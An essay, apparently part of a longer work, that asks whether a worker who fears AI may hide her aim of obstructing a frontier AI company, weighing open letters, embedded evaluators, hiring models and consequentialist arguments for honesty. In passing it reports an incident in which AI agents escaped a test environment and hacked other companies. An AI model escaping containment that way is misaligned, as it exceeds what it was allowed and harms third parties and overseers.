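A much larger group spoke openly in July 2026, when the letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the day the letter appeared, with 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Carlsmith and Jacob Coxon both signed by name, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months later.

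Some signatories went well beyond the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who described "a deadly race" and wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, said that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Both put their names to these views, which are close to Mira's, while working at a frontier company. But Gao and Carroll want everyone to slow down together, whereas Mira wants one company to drop its main project whatever the others do.

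It is harder to say whether the employees influenced their leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it, so employees were hardly defying their employers by signing. A recent incident had also alarmed the leaders. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that, a week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Sam Altman said that the incident had forced a pause in training, and later that the pace of development might have to be controlled. The letter may have strengthened a change of mind that had already begun.

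The signatories also accepted cautious wording to attract more signatures. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the policy specialist Peter Wildeford had talked to many of them and said they didn't want a pause. Nate Soares, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, complained that the wording was too soft. He objected in particular to the phrase "to realize AI's potential", which implies that the technology is a good thing that needs a little extra care. Mowshowitz would also have gone further than the letter, but thought that fewer people would have signed a stronger one.

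Most employees did not sign. An early count in Mowshowitz's article, which used LinkedIn's staff numbers, put the share who did at 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Nearly a quarter of the people on the saved list withheld their names, perhaps because they feared for their careers or disliked publicity. They stated a view publicly without telling their employer who held it, and they deceived nobody. Mira could do the same in any job she already had.

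### Outsiders with a desk inside

Since October 2026, a few people have had much of an insider's access without pretending to be ordinary employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and assesses their risks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave six METR staff equipment and workspace, and kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explained that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

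Three weeks after the announcement, the team published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence for them, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose that this evidence had been redacted.

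Even in that form, the report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to letting AI build more powerful AI by itself, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and some people called for new regulation. As an employee, Mira might have seen the same evidence, but she would have had no agreed right to publish her conclusions.

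OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who test only a finished model cannot catch problems that arise earlier, as the hacking incident had. It then sent six people to OpenAI for four months, while Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot, which it described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

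Outside evaluators at OpenAI work under tighter restrictions than employees do. Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but researchers told NPR that no evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

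Apollo also may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. But OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the limits on its work as essential to the agreement. Readers can therefore allow for what the evaluators could not see or say. They could not do the same for a report from somebody whose motive they didn't know.

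None of these evaluators can stop a project. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has there. These are serious limits on a would-be regulator, but a weaker reason for Mira to hide her motive, since she would have no authority over the company either and could lose her access as soon as somebody found out.

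She might apply to an organisation like METR herself, but she should state her view there too. Evaluators need to be willing to report that a system is safer than they feared, and one who secretly wanted a bad result would damage trust in the whole evaluation process if anybody found out.

### Where the open routes may be closed

The companies that have let evaluators in are mostly those whose leaders already talk about the danger. Mowshowitz noticed that one developer, SpaceX's xAI, was conspicuously missing from the letter. Other companies might not welcome evaluators or declared critics, and any company can narrow an evaluator's access when that access becomes inconvenient.

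Concealment can become the better option at a company that rejects nearly all critics. Suppose Mira's chance of being hired openly is only 0.05, and that she would have 1.5 units of influence there, because managers who won't hire critics are unlikely to listen to one. An open application is worth 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 units. If she hides her aim, her chance is still 0.5 but her influence is only 1 unit, so the plan is worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.3 × 2) = 0.2 units, more than twice as much. But a concealed hiring is worth only 0.4 units even if the job itself does no harm, so she would do better with any outside work worth more than that.

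At such a company, outsiders may have powers that an employee lacks. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier companies to slow development together until safety work catches up. The companies can ignore that request, but they have to follow the laws these lawmakers wrote.

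## What happens to trust if concealed joining becomes common?

If a company finds out why Mira came, it will look again at her work, and then at everyone else who applied with the same worries, even though most of them told the truth at their interviews.

### A small model of hiring

Suppose a hundred engineers who say they worry about AI apply to a frontier company. Most of them plan to do the job and argue openly. A few plan to obstruct the main project, and the company can't tell which, so it has to treat all hundred alike. The honest ones are worse off because of the others. Economists call this adverse selection. Buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one will only pay the price of an average car, so the owner of a good one gets less than it is worth.

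The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An honest engineer from this group is worth V to the company, compared with the best applicant from outside the group. A hidden opponent costs it L. If h is the share of hidden opponents, the average hire is worth

(1 − h) × V − h × L

The company gains by hiring from the group only while this is above zero, which means only while

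h < V / (V + L)

If V = 1 and L = 19, the limit is 1/20, or 5 per cent. A loss that large is plausible if one obstructive engineer can waste a whole team's work.

Suppose an honest hire is worth 1 to a company and a hidden opponent is worth −19. If four of 100 applicants are hidden opponents, the average hire is worth 0.96 − 0.76 = 0.2. If six are, the average is 0.94 − 1.14 = −0.2, and the company does best to reject everybody, including the 94 honest applicants. Honest applicants lose out even when there are only four opponents. Each is worth 1, but a company that values them at 0.2 will be slow to give them access to its best models or a say in its plans.

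The limit depends heavily on L. If a hidden opponent does only as much harm as an honest engineer does good, the limit is 50 per cent, and if she does 99 times as much harm, it is 1 per cent. So if Mira hides her motive, she does the other applicants much less harm by arguing than by obstructing, provided the company can tell the difference. It may not be able to, because a manager who learns that she hid her motive will wonder whether each missed deadline was deliberate.

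The company also has to act on its own estimate of h, not the true figure. A false rumour of hidden opponents could therefore ruin honest applicants' prospects, while ten real opponents whom nobody suspects don't affect those prospects.

### Interviews, monitoring and long acquaintance

An employer can screen applicants before hiring them. Suppose the hundred applicants include ten hidden opponents, twice the limit, and that an interview catches eight of them but wrongly rejects nine of the 90 honest applicants. Of the 83 who pass, two are hidden opponents, or 2.4 per cent, so the company can hire again. With an interview that good, it could keep hiring until hidden opponents made up about 19 per cent of applicants. But the nine honest applicants would still lose a job because of the hidden opponents.

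But an interview may mostly screen out candid applicants. Suppose the company rejects anyone who admits to serious doubts about the project. Sixty of the 90 honest applicants admit to such doubts and are rejected, while eight of the ten hidden opponents feign enthusiasm and pass. Hidden opponents now make up eight of the remaining 38 applicants, or 21 per cent, about double their original share. The company has also taught next year's applicants to hide their doubts.

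Whether any AI company filters out safety-minded people is a matter of opinion. In the comments on the LessWrong post *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, one person argued that a company has in effect done so if such people stop applying and those already there feel sidelined. Another explanation in the discussion was that many people with strong views had worked there and left.

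Monitoring reduces L, because a company that notices obstruction early loses less from it. If monitoring cut L from 19 to 4 and had no other effect, the limit would rise to 20 per cent. If it also lowered the value of an honest engineer from 1 to 0.8, because people work less well when they are watched and can't get at the data they need, the limit would be 0.8/4.8, or about 17 per cent.

Frontier companies are already paying for more monitoring. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) reported that the recruitment-data firm Revelio Labs had counted 33 job postings at Anthropic in 2026 for work against insider threats, up from 14 the year before, and 22 at OpenAI, up from 9. OpenAI has put turnstiles and walled-off areas in its offices, according to Constantin, and even senior vice-presidents at Meta need approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. The companies mainly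 fear foreign spies and leaks. A month before the Huxiu article, a recording device had turned up behind the television in a meeting room for OpenAI's executives. But the security checks also apply to engineers with nothing to hide.

A company can learn more about an applicant from someone it has dealt with repeatedly than from an interview. If a professor has sent it twelve good engineers over ten years, the company will believe her when she vouches for a thirteenth, partly because she would lose its trust if she were wrong. If one of the twelve turns out to have been a hidden opponent, her next recommendation counts for less, which hurts a student who has never met that opponent. Repeated dealings give weaker protection against somebody who plans to behave perfectly for three years and then obstruct once, since that person may not need anyone's trust afterwards.

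### What contractors did about salting

With salting, employers did learn that some applicants were hiding their purpose. In *Covert Union Organizing*, Fine (1998) gathered experts' advice for American employers three years after the Supreme Court ruled that the law protects paid organisers. The experts told employers to check every finalist's references, look for employment gaps that might hide union work, and reject anyone who gave false information. They also suggested strict rules against soliciting colleagues at work and holding second jobs.

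Because employers may not single out organisers, they had to apply these policies to everybody. Someone who had been ill for a year would have to explain the gap, and someone with an evening job in a restaurant could face discipline for it. Fine warned that such policies might damage morale. An AI company would probably be free to aim its checks at people who have published worries about AI or worked for safety groups. The honest members of that group would then bear most of the burden, rather than the whole workforce sharing it.

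In the most striking figures in Fine's article, organisers who concealed their purpose were hired more often. Michael Van Gordon, who organised sheet metal workers in Indianapolis, said that organisers who stated their purpose had filled in about 7,000 applications over eight years and got two jobs. Those who hid it did considerably better, though he wouldn't say by how much. One class of apprentices made 1,780 applications to 279 non-union companies, and 35 organisers got in. That is about one hire per 50 applications, compared with one per 3,500 for the open method. Van Gordon's union taught its salts to be the hardest workers on the site and then to announce who they were. This is close to Mira's option of staying silent at the interview and telling her manager soon afterwards.

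Most of the contractors behind the 7,000 refusals presumably didn't want a union, and would have turned away a declared organiser even if no organiser had ever hidden their motive. The refusals therefore shouldn't be blamed on the covert salts. The figures show how employers treat people whose aim they reject, but they are poor evidence on whether hidden applicants hurt the chances of open ones. If Mira says she wants the project stopped, she may well be in the organisers' position. An engineer who only wants more safety tests is not, and has more to lose if the company assumes she wants the same thing as Mira.

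### Colleagues, evaluators and the public

Engineers tell each other things they wouldn't put in a report, such as that a test result looked odd or a manager is rushing. If a colleague were exposed as a hidden opponent of the company, they would probably say less of this to anyone known for worrying about safety, even though that person may be the one who needs to hear about the odd result.

A dispute at OpenAI gives some idea of how this might happen, although it did not involve hidden motives. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. The three disputed this. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its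 runaway AI agents, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. In an open letter quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the researchers wrote that what people were saying about the firings had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak".

They were parties to the quarrel and were describing other people's fear, so their account is weak evidence. Still, if three dismissals over the handling of information can have that effect, a proven case of concealed joining could easily have a worse one, because anyone who had socialised with the hidden opponent would look like a possible accomplice.

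Outside evaluators need staff to talk to them and the company to give them access. A company that had just found a hidden opponent among its engineers would be unlikely to loosen limits like those OpenAI already puts on Apollo's conversations with staff. It would also scrutinise the evaluators more closely, many of whom share Mira's fears.

Public warnings would lose credibility for a different reason. People take an insider's warning seriously partly because insiders normally want their company to succeed. Jacob Coxon's warning carried weight because he was speaking against a business that had employed him. If the public knew that some engineers join these companies to stop them, people could explain any such warning by supposing that the insider had opposed the company from the start, and the company's press office would be quick to suggest this.

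Some people would copy Mira for worse ends, for instance by getting a job at METR to weaken its tests. Safety groups are small and mostly rely on people meaning what they say. A company that can advertise 22 jobs for catching insiders is far better defended, so safety groups would probably lose more if both sides concealed their motives.

Such people could also use Mira's secret against her, since someone with something to hide is easier to pressure. Constantin reports that Anthropic warns in its stock-market filing that competitors and state-backed actors could put pressure on staff after they join.

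### Accusations of infiltration

For years, critics have accused people who fear AI of infiltrating institutions, mostly in Washington. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which Politico published in October 2023, described more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, placed the fellows. Open Philanthropy funded their salaries. It is a foundation close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good.

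Much of this was public. Horizon's website carried the fellows' biographies, and Open Philanthropy said on a web page that they would help draft legislation. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such salaries. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian nevertheless said of the foundation's influence, "It's all kind of hidden". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to hide where the fellows came from.

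Several facts made the denials easier for critics to doubt, though they were minor compared with a plan to obstruct an employer's main project. Horizon said that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophes, while also valuing a range of views, and Horizon's page no longer contained that wording. Open Philanthropy would not say how much it had spent on the fellows since its first grant of nearly $3 million. A researcher at RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, had circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI and asked recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND explained that the plan was not yet final.

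Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, from December 2023, quoted a biosecurity researcher who called the whole effort "an epic infiltration" and asked for anonymity to avoid trouble with funders linked to effective altruism. It also quoted Roel Dobbe, a safety researcher at Delft University of Technology, who had stopped calling his field AI safety because "it's a tainted word now" and calls it systems safety instead. Dobbe blamed effective altruists for taking over the discussion. He did not say that they had deceived anyone, but he did change how he described himself because of what others had done under the same name.

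Individuals have also been accused of infiltration. The Daily Beast's *the ai doomers have infiltrated washington* made the accusation about an appointee to the U.S. government's AI Safety Institute, although the appointee's views were no secret.

In November 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent a billion dollars to make Americans distrust AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced much of the money behind hundreds of groups to a few donors. Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, said that a risk is no less serious because some rich people believe in it.

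Sacks returned to the subject in March 2026, when he shared an essay by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel about Humans First, a campaign for more public control of AI. The essay, Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, described the campaign as a fake grassroots movement through which effective altruists hoped to reach conservatives. X counted more than 21 million views of Sacks's post, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Joe Allen, one of the conservatives Schachtel said the founders had targeted, told NBC, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged". An organiser said that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had incubated the campaign and lent it money to start.

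That explanation did not end the suspicion. Two months later, the Washington Examiner was still asking, in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), whether the campaign's best-known conservative was its "witting or unwitting" front. The newspaper also retold the story of the Horizon fellows in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, years after their names and funding had become public.

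### A quarrel among insiders

Some of the harshest doubts come from people who share the fear of AI. In a LessWrong exchange in November 2025, one participant guessed that deliberate deception is more likely in dealings with the AI safety community than with a typical political party, university department or religion. Of the groups compared, the participant thought only AI companies and the U.S. military warranted more wariness. The participant also estimated that about half the community works at AI companies, so the two groups overlap.

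The explanation was that many people in AI safety are unusually capable and believe good results justify a great deal, so when they do decide to deceive someone, they plan it well. The main example was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave heavily to effective altruist causes before he was convicted of stealing from customers.

Another participant had spent ten years in the community without seeing people plan to manipulate others' beliefs in this way. This participant's employer, which explains AI to policymakers, tested its messages on volunteers to find out what confused them, but had strict rules about saying what its staff really believed, including what they were unsure of. The participant considered FTX and one other notorious group outliers, and so not evidence that such deception was routine. The first participant conceded that the examples had not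 been shown to be typical, but thought that most people who plan their messages that carefully are not as frank about their beliefs. A third suspected that self-deception was more common than planned deceit, because people who find a claim useful slowly come to believe it.

Nobody in the exchange had collected any figures, and an insider's impression depends a good deal on which insiders they know. The exchange is still awkward for Mira, because if her plan came out, it would give those who tell outsiders to be wary a new example that fits the explanation perfectly.

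### Does honesty buy any trust?

Someone defending Mira could cite all these accusations. Critics called the Horizon fellows infiltrators even though a website listed their names and employers. The defender could argue that if people who hide very little are still accused of infiltration, honesty has gained them little, and Mira may as well have the advantages of concealment along with the blame.

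She can also point out that companies act on what they believe about hidden opponents. If nobody finds out about her, she changes no one's beliefs, and no honest applicant loses a job because of her. If somebody does find out, she is one engineer in an industry that already expects spies, so her case may hardly change a company's estimate of how many applicants are lying. Trust falls when the practice is widespread, and whether it spreads does not depend on her.

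This is a serious argument, but Sacks and the anonymous researcher were not hiring engineers, and the companies that were went on employing people who said openly that AI might kill everyone. Carlsmith joined Anthropic in the same month that Sacks complained of a Doomer Industrial Complex. In the model's terms, years of accusations in the press have apparently not pushed these companies' estimates of h past their limits. A manager can compare an accusation in the press with the worried colleagues he already knows, but if he finds a real hidden opponent on his own team, he will remember that experience instead.

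Openness also earned campaigners some trust in Washington. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, doubted that AI posed the threats they described to him, and wondered why so few of them raised its present harms. But he told Politico, "I believe that they believe what they're saying". He could disagree with them without having to guess at their motives. Horizon, too, could answer its critics by pointing to what it had published. Mira could not rebut a charge that she had hidden her motive, because it would be true.

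As for staying undiscovered, the earlier invented example can now include the other applicants. In its first version, a concealed hiring was worth 2.4 units of good, an open hiring was worth 4, and the chance of discovery was 0.3. Suppose that discovery leads the company to reject n honest applicants it would otherwise have hired, and that they find nothing as useful to do elsewhere. Mira's concealed hiring is then worth

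2.4 − 0.3 × 4 × n

If n is 2, this comes to zero. The open and concealed applications were equal before, so losing even one honest applicant puts the open one ahead.

The chance that at least one person is discovered also grows with the number of people who reason as she does. If ten engineers each have an independent 0.3 chance of discovery, the chance that all ten stay hidden is 0.7^10, or just under 3 per cent. Each engineer can be right to think that she will probably get away with it, but the companies will still almost certainly learn that people do this.

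Nobody knows how large n would be, because no one has measured how many applicants to AI companies hide an aim like Mira's, or how a company treats safety-minded applicants after catching one who did. There seems to be no public case of a frontier company exposing an engineer who joined in order to obstruct it, so it has not been possible to study the effect on later applicants. I can only guess, but the answer probably differs between companies. Managers at Anthropic know hundreds of worried colleagues and can compare one who deceived them with the rest. At a company with hardly any such staff, Mira might be the only example its managers had.

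## Should someone who cares only about results still keep a rule of honesty?

Whether Mira would do more harm than good by hiding her motive depends partly on how many honest applicants would suffer if the company found her out, which she can't know. She could act on a guess, or she could decide that people who have to guess so much should keep a firm rule against deceiving employers, even if they care only about results.

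### Judging acts, judging rules and making decisions

Act consequentialism is the view that an act is wrong if the person could have done something with better results. Suppose Mira also uses this view to make decisions, estimating the results of each version of her application and choosing the best. She will then lie whenever she expects version D to have even slightly better results than version A.

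Hardly any consequentialist recommends deciding every case by calculating the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives four reasons. People often don't know what their acts will lead to, and finding out may take more time and effort than the decision is worth. They miscalculate, especially when they are biased or in a hurry. And if people knew that everybody decided this way, they might fear that others would lie or break promises after convincing themselves it was for the best. Philosophers still disagree about whether trust would collapse in such a society.

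Mira has most of these problems. She doesn't know how the company treats declared opponents, and she can't easily ask its recruiters without giving herself away. She also isn't a neutral judge, because she gets interesting work and a large salary if she decides to hide her views and take the job. In *Toby Ord on the perils of maximising the good that you do*, Ord, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, gives a small example of such bias. Someone visiting a friend decides that one of the friend's possessions would create more happiness if the visitor owned it, and takes it when they leave.

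Many consequentialists therefore judge acts by their results but make decisions by following rules. Ord compares this to the pursuit of happiness. Someone who wonders every morning which cereal would make them happiest will probably be less happy than someone who just eats breakfast. Similarly, Mira might do more good over her life by never lying to get a job than by considering each lie separately. The rule will sometimes lead her to an act with worse results than lying. Critics find it paradoxical that, under the same theory, a person can decide in the right way and still do the wrong thing.

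Rule consequentialists avoid the paradox by also using rules to settle what is right. In the philosopher Brad Hooker's version, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if 90 per cent of each new generation grew up accepting it. Mira would have to consider what would happen if nearly everyone thought it acceptable to hide their aims from an employer they believed to be dangerous. Kant asked a similar question, but Hooker's answer depends on the good and harm that would follow.

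Suppose only one in twenty of the people who used this exception were right about their employer. The exception would do good overall only if each person who was right did more than 19 times as much good as each person who was wrong did harm. Mira is trying to save everyone's life, but even that may not meet the condition. Some of the people who were wrong would be obstructing regulators and safety teams with the same aim, so their harm could be as great as the good she hopes to do.

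A rule consequentialist also counts the burden of teaching a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a simple code with a complicated one that would be worth 5 units more once people had accepted it. Teaching the complicated code would be 6 units more burdensome, so the simple code is better overall. An exception for Mira would complicate the rule, because it would have to specify how dangerous the employer must be, how good the evidence must be and what she may do once inside.

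Hooker includes a rule that people should prevent disasters, even if that means breaking other rules. This clearly covers lying to a murderer at the door, but it covers Mira's case less clearly, because well-informed people disagree about whether there will be a disaster, and she has other ways of trying to prevent one.

### Choosing as if everyone could see

In *Integrity for consequentialists*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016) proposed a different rule for people who care about results. He compares the results of his options, as an act consequentialist would, but pretends that choosing an option causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who chooses it. If he is thinking of passing on a friend's secret, he counts among the bad results that the friend would have known this about him beforehand and never told him the secret.

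In the earlier invented example, Mira raised her chance of getting the job from 0.3 to 0.5 by hiding her aim. This worked only because the interviewer didn't know that she hides her aims from companies she opposes. If he had known, her chance would have been 0.3 at best. Even if being hired this way were still worth 2.4 units, her plan would be worth no more than 0.3 × 2.4 = 0.72, compared with 1.2 for an open application.

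She would also lose credibility at companies she admires, because employers who know that she would praise a project she wanted to stop learn nothing when she praises one she likes. Christiano accepts that this loss depends on what people believe she would do in other circumstances. Hoffman's *Taking integrity literally* quotes him on a person who hides Anne Frank's family. Christiano says the neighbours need not learn that this person is a dissident, only that the person would act subversively if they were one.

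In reality, nobody can see Mira's character directly, so people form their expectations of her in other ways. *Integrity for consequentialists* lists the main ones: their past dealings with her, their dealings with similar people, her reputation, their reasoning about what she is likely to do, and their attempts to read her face and manner. Her decision affects some of these and is connected with the others. Christiano thinks that together they give her roughly the same reasons she would have if everyone could see her character.

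Some of the connections count only if one accepts an unusual decision theory. Most people consider only what their act will cause, and nothing Mira does tomorrow can change what the interviewer expected yesterday. Christiano uses updateless decision theory, under which people should follow the policy that would have been best from the start, given that others may have predicted it.

The discussion under his essay mentions a standard example, Parfit's hitchhiker. A man is stranded in the desert, and a driver who is very good at reading faces will take him to town only if he is going to pay on arrival. Once in town, the man would gain nothing by paying. But if he is the sort of person who would then refuse, the driver sees this and leaves him in the desert, so he would do better to be someone who pays.

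Mira's interviewer is not nearly as good at reading people. He has never dealt with her, has perhaps an hour to talk to her, and isn't looking for opponents because he rarely meets one. Christiano's argument is weakest here, and rests mainly on her connection with similar people. If other engineers who fear AI have read the same arguments and decide as she does, the company will learn from them what to expect of her. An opponent whose reasons few people shared would have less cause to worry about this.

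Christiano has a separate argument for people who think they will probably get away with it. Suppose a deceiver has a 5 per cent chance of discovery instead of 50 per cent. Christiano expects whoever finds out to react up to ten times as strongly, which would leave the expected cost unchanged:

0.5 × 1 = 0.05 × 10

People react more strongly to deception they seldom catch, partly because they need a larger penalty to deter it. They have also seen fewer cases, so each one changes their opinion more. And they tend to think that someone who cheats when detection is unlikely has revealed their real character.

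But penalties have a limit. In the invented example, Mira had a 0.3 chance of discovery, which would do 2 units of harm, so the expected harm was 0.6. If the chance were only 0.03, discovery would have to do 20 units of harm to keep the expected harm the same. Mira's whole influence was worth 3 units, so the company couldn't take 20 from her. The harm could reach 20 only if most of it fell on other people, for example if the company also turned away four or five honest applicants worth 4 units each. A selfish deceiver might ignore the harm to them, but Mira can't if she cares about results for everyone.

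Christiano's rule allows some lies. If someone asks him a question he doesn't want to answer, and declining would reveal the answer, he will probably lie. Mira might claim the same exception if an interviewer asks whether she plans to have children, or whether she supports the project. She would lose little if every employer knew she lied about her plans for children, because they don't need the answer to judge her work. But if they knew she lied about wanting to stop their projects, they wouldn't hire her for work on which they had to trust her.

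Hoffman objects that a person who always considers what others would think gives hostile people too much power. A violent gang could demand that its neighbours prove their integrity by helping it, and Christiano's rule contains no principle for ignoring the gang. Mira might likewise argue that a reckless company's opinion of her doesn't matter. But she needs the trust of colleagues, outside evaluators and future employers, most of whom she doesn't regard as enemies.

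Six years later, Christiano still broadly endorsed the essay and called acting with integrity "an unusually robust ethical conclusion". But he was less sure about the whole subject. He thought his earlier attempts to justify every moral intuition by its results had involved some wishful reasoning, and he had become more sympathetic to norms that don't depend on results.

People may trust someone less if they know that her honesty rests on a calculation about results. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* points out that it is easier to trust someone who hates lying than someone who merely doesn't want a reputation for it. So a consequentialist may have a reason to make honesty a side constraint, which is a rule that a person won't break even for better results. She would become someone who really minds deceiving people and no longer calculates whether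 to do it.

### Why a group has more to lose

*Considering Considerateness*, by Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt at the Centre for Effective Altruism, argued that people who work together to do good should be more considerate than ordinary morality requires. The direct benefits of being friendly or reliable are usually small, but the indirect benefits can be large, because members of the community cooperate better and outsiders think better of all of them. Schubert told Robert Wiblin in an interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Stefan Schubert on why it’s a bad idea to break the rules*) that by considerateness the paper meant following social norms, not simply being nice. He thought that norms of honesty might be especially important.

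Schubert gives the example of a fundraiser who exaggerates how much good a charity does. The fundraiser sees the extra donations but not the loss of trust, which is spread among many people and hard to measure. Wiblin added that the harm grows with the size of the group, because one person's exaggeration lowers trust in every member. It does ten times as much harm in a group of a hundred as in a group of ten, but brings in no more money.

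This assumes that each member loses as much trust in the large group as in the small one. A careful observer would learn less about the other members from one liar in a hundred than from one in ten, so the total harm might hardly grow with the size of the group. But people are not always so careful, and one memorable case can affect how they see everyone connected with it. A few people committed the fraud at FTX, and critics still cite it as a reason to distrust a movement of thousands.

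*The extraordinary value of ordinary norms* compares a community's trust to its water supply. Dumping a little rubbish in the water is convenient and does no noticeable harm, but if everyone does it, they ruin the supply. Mira depends on that trust herself, because the company will listen to her warnings only if it trusts people who worry about AI.

Schubert accepted that the benefit of breaking a norm can be very large, and Mira would say that preventing human extinction is such a case. But many others in AI safety also think their work helps to prevent extinction. If that belief excuses her, it excuses them too, and the group loses the trust that made the norm worth having.

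### Could concealed joining be a secret exception?

Mira could accept all this and still reply that the harm comes from people reacting to concealment they know about, so there is no harm if nobody finds out. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century English utilitarian philosopher, took this reply seriously. Utilitarians are consequentialists who judge results by how much happiness they contain.

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, first describes a lie that could be justified even if everyone told it. A man is asked how he voted in a secret ballot and gives a false answer. If everyone did this, people would stop believing what anybody said about their vote, which would only help to keep the ballot secret. Mira can't use this defence, because if employers stopped believing what applicants said about their aims, honest applicants would suffer and nobody would gain.

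Sidgwick then turns to acts that do harm only if many people do them. An army might break a bridge by marching over it, but this doesn't mean that a single traveller endangers it. *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism* (Voiron and Puumala, 2025) applies his ideas to climate change, where perhaps no one person's emissions are necessary or sufficient for any harm. Taking a job with a hidden motive doesn't fit this pattern well, because one exposed opponent might be enough to turn a company against a whole group.

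Celibacy is a closer comparison. It would be a disaster if everyone chose it, but one person may still choose it, because most people want families and will go on wanting them even if they think celibacy is permissible. Sidgwick thinks that honesty is more fragile, because it depends on people believing that lying is wrong, and that belief would decay if they came to accept that anyone may lie when they like. A person who lies while relying on the honesty of others must therefore assume that they won't reason as she does, which nobody could assume in a society of enlightened utilitarians.

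Most people are not utilitarians, so Sidgwick concludes that it may sometimes be right to do in secret what would be wrong in public. He admits this sounds paradoxical, and says that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret". He thinks a conscientious person could very rarely be sure enough of the circumstances to act on this opinion.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick's view in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They call it esoteric morality and argue that it follows from consequentialism, even if people dislike some of its implications. As *Singer and the Noble Lie* explains, they hold that some acts are right only if virtually nobody learns of them, which limits how often people may do them.

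The philosopher Bernard Williams called this "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of British colonial governors. As Singer explains in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, the charge is that officials teach simple rules to the people they govern, then quietly break those rules when they think it is for the best. Singer agrees that the colonial attitude is objectionable, but denies that esoteric morality depends on it, because people can have good reasons to keep an exception secret without believing they belong to a superior race or class.

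That answers only part of the charge. Mira doesn't rule over her colleagues, but she wants them to keep a rule she has exempted herself from, because she believes she understands the danger better than they do. In *Publicity in morality*, Hooker (2010) replied to de Lazari-Radek and Singer that moral rules must be suitable for teaching publicly and for people to justify themselves to one another. Mira couldn't justify herself to the interviewer with a rule that worked only while he didn't know about it.

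Hooker also points out that, for an act consequentialist, an act can be right even though other people ought to blame and punish the person who does it. Sidgwick, for example, thought that rebellions are sometimes necessary, but that governments should still resist them and punish the leaders of those that fail, because otherwise people would rebel without good reason. A consequentialist could therefore think that Mira was right to hide her motive and that the company would be right to dismiss her for it.

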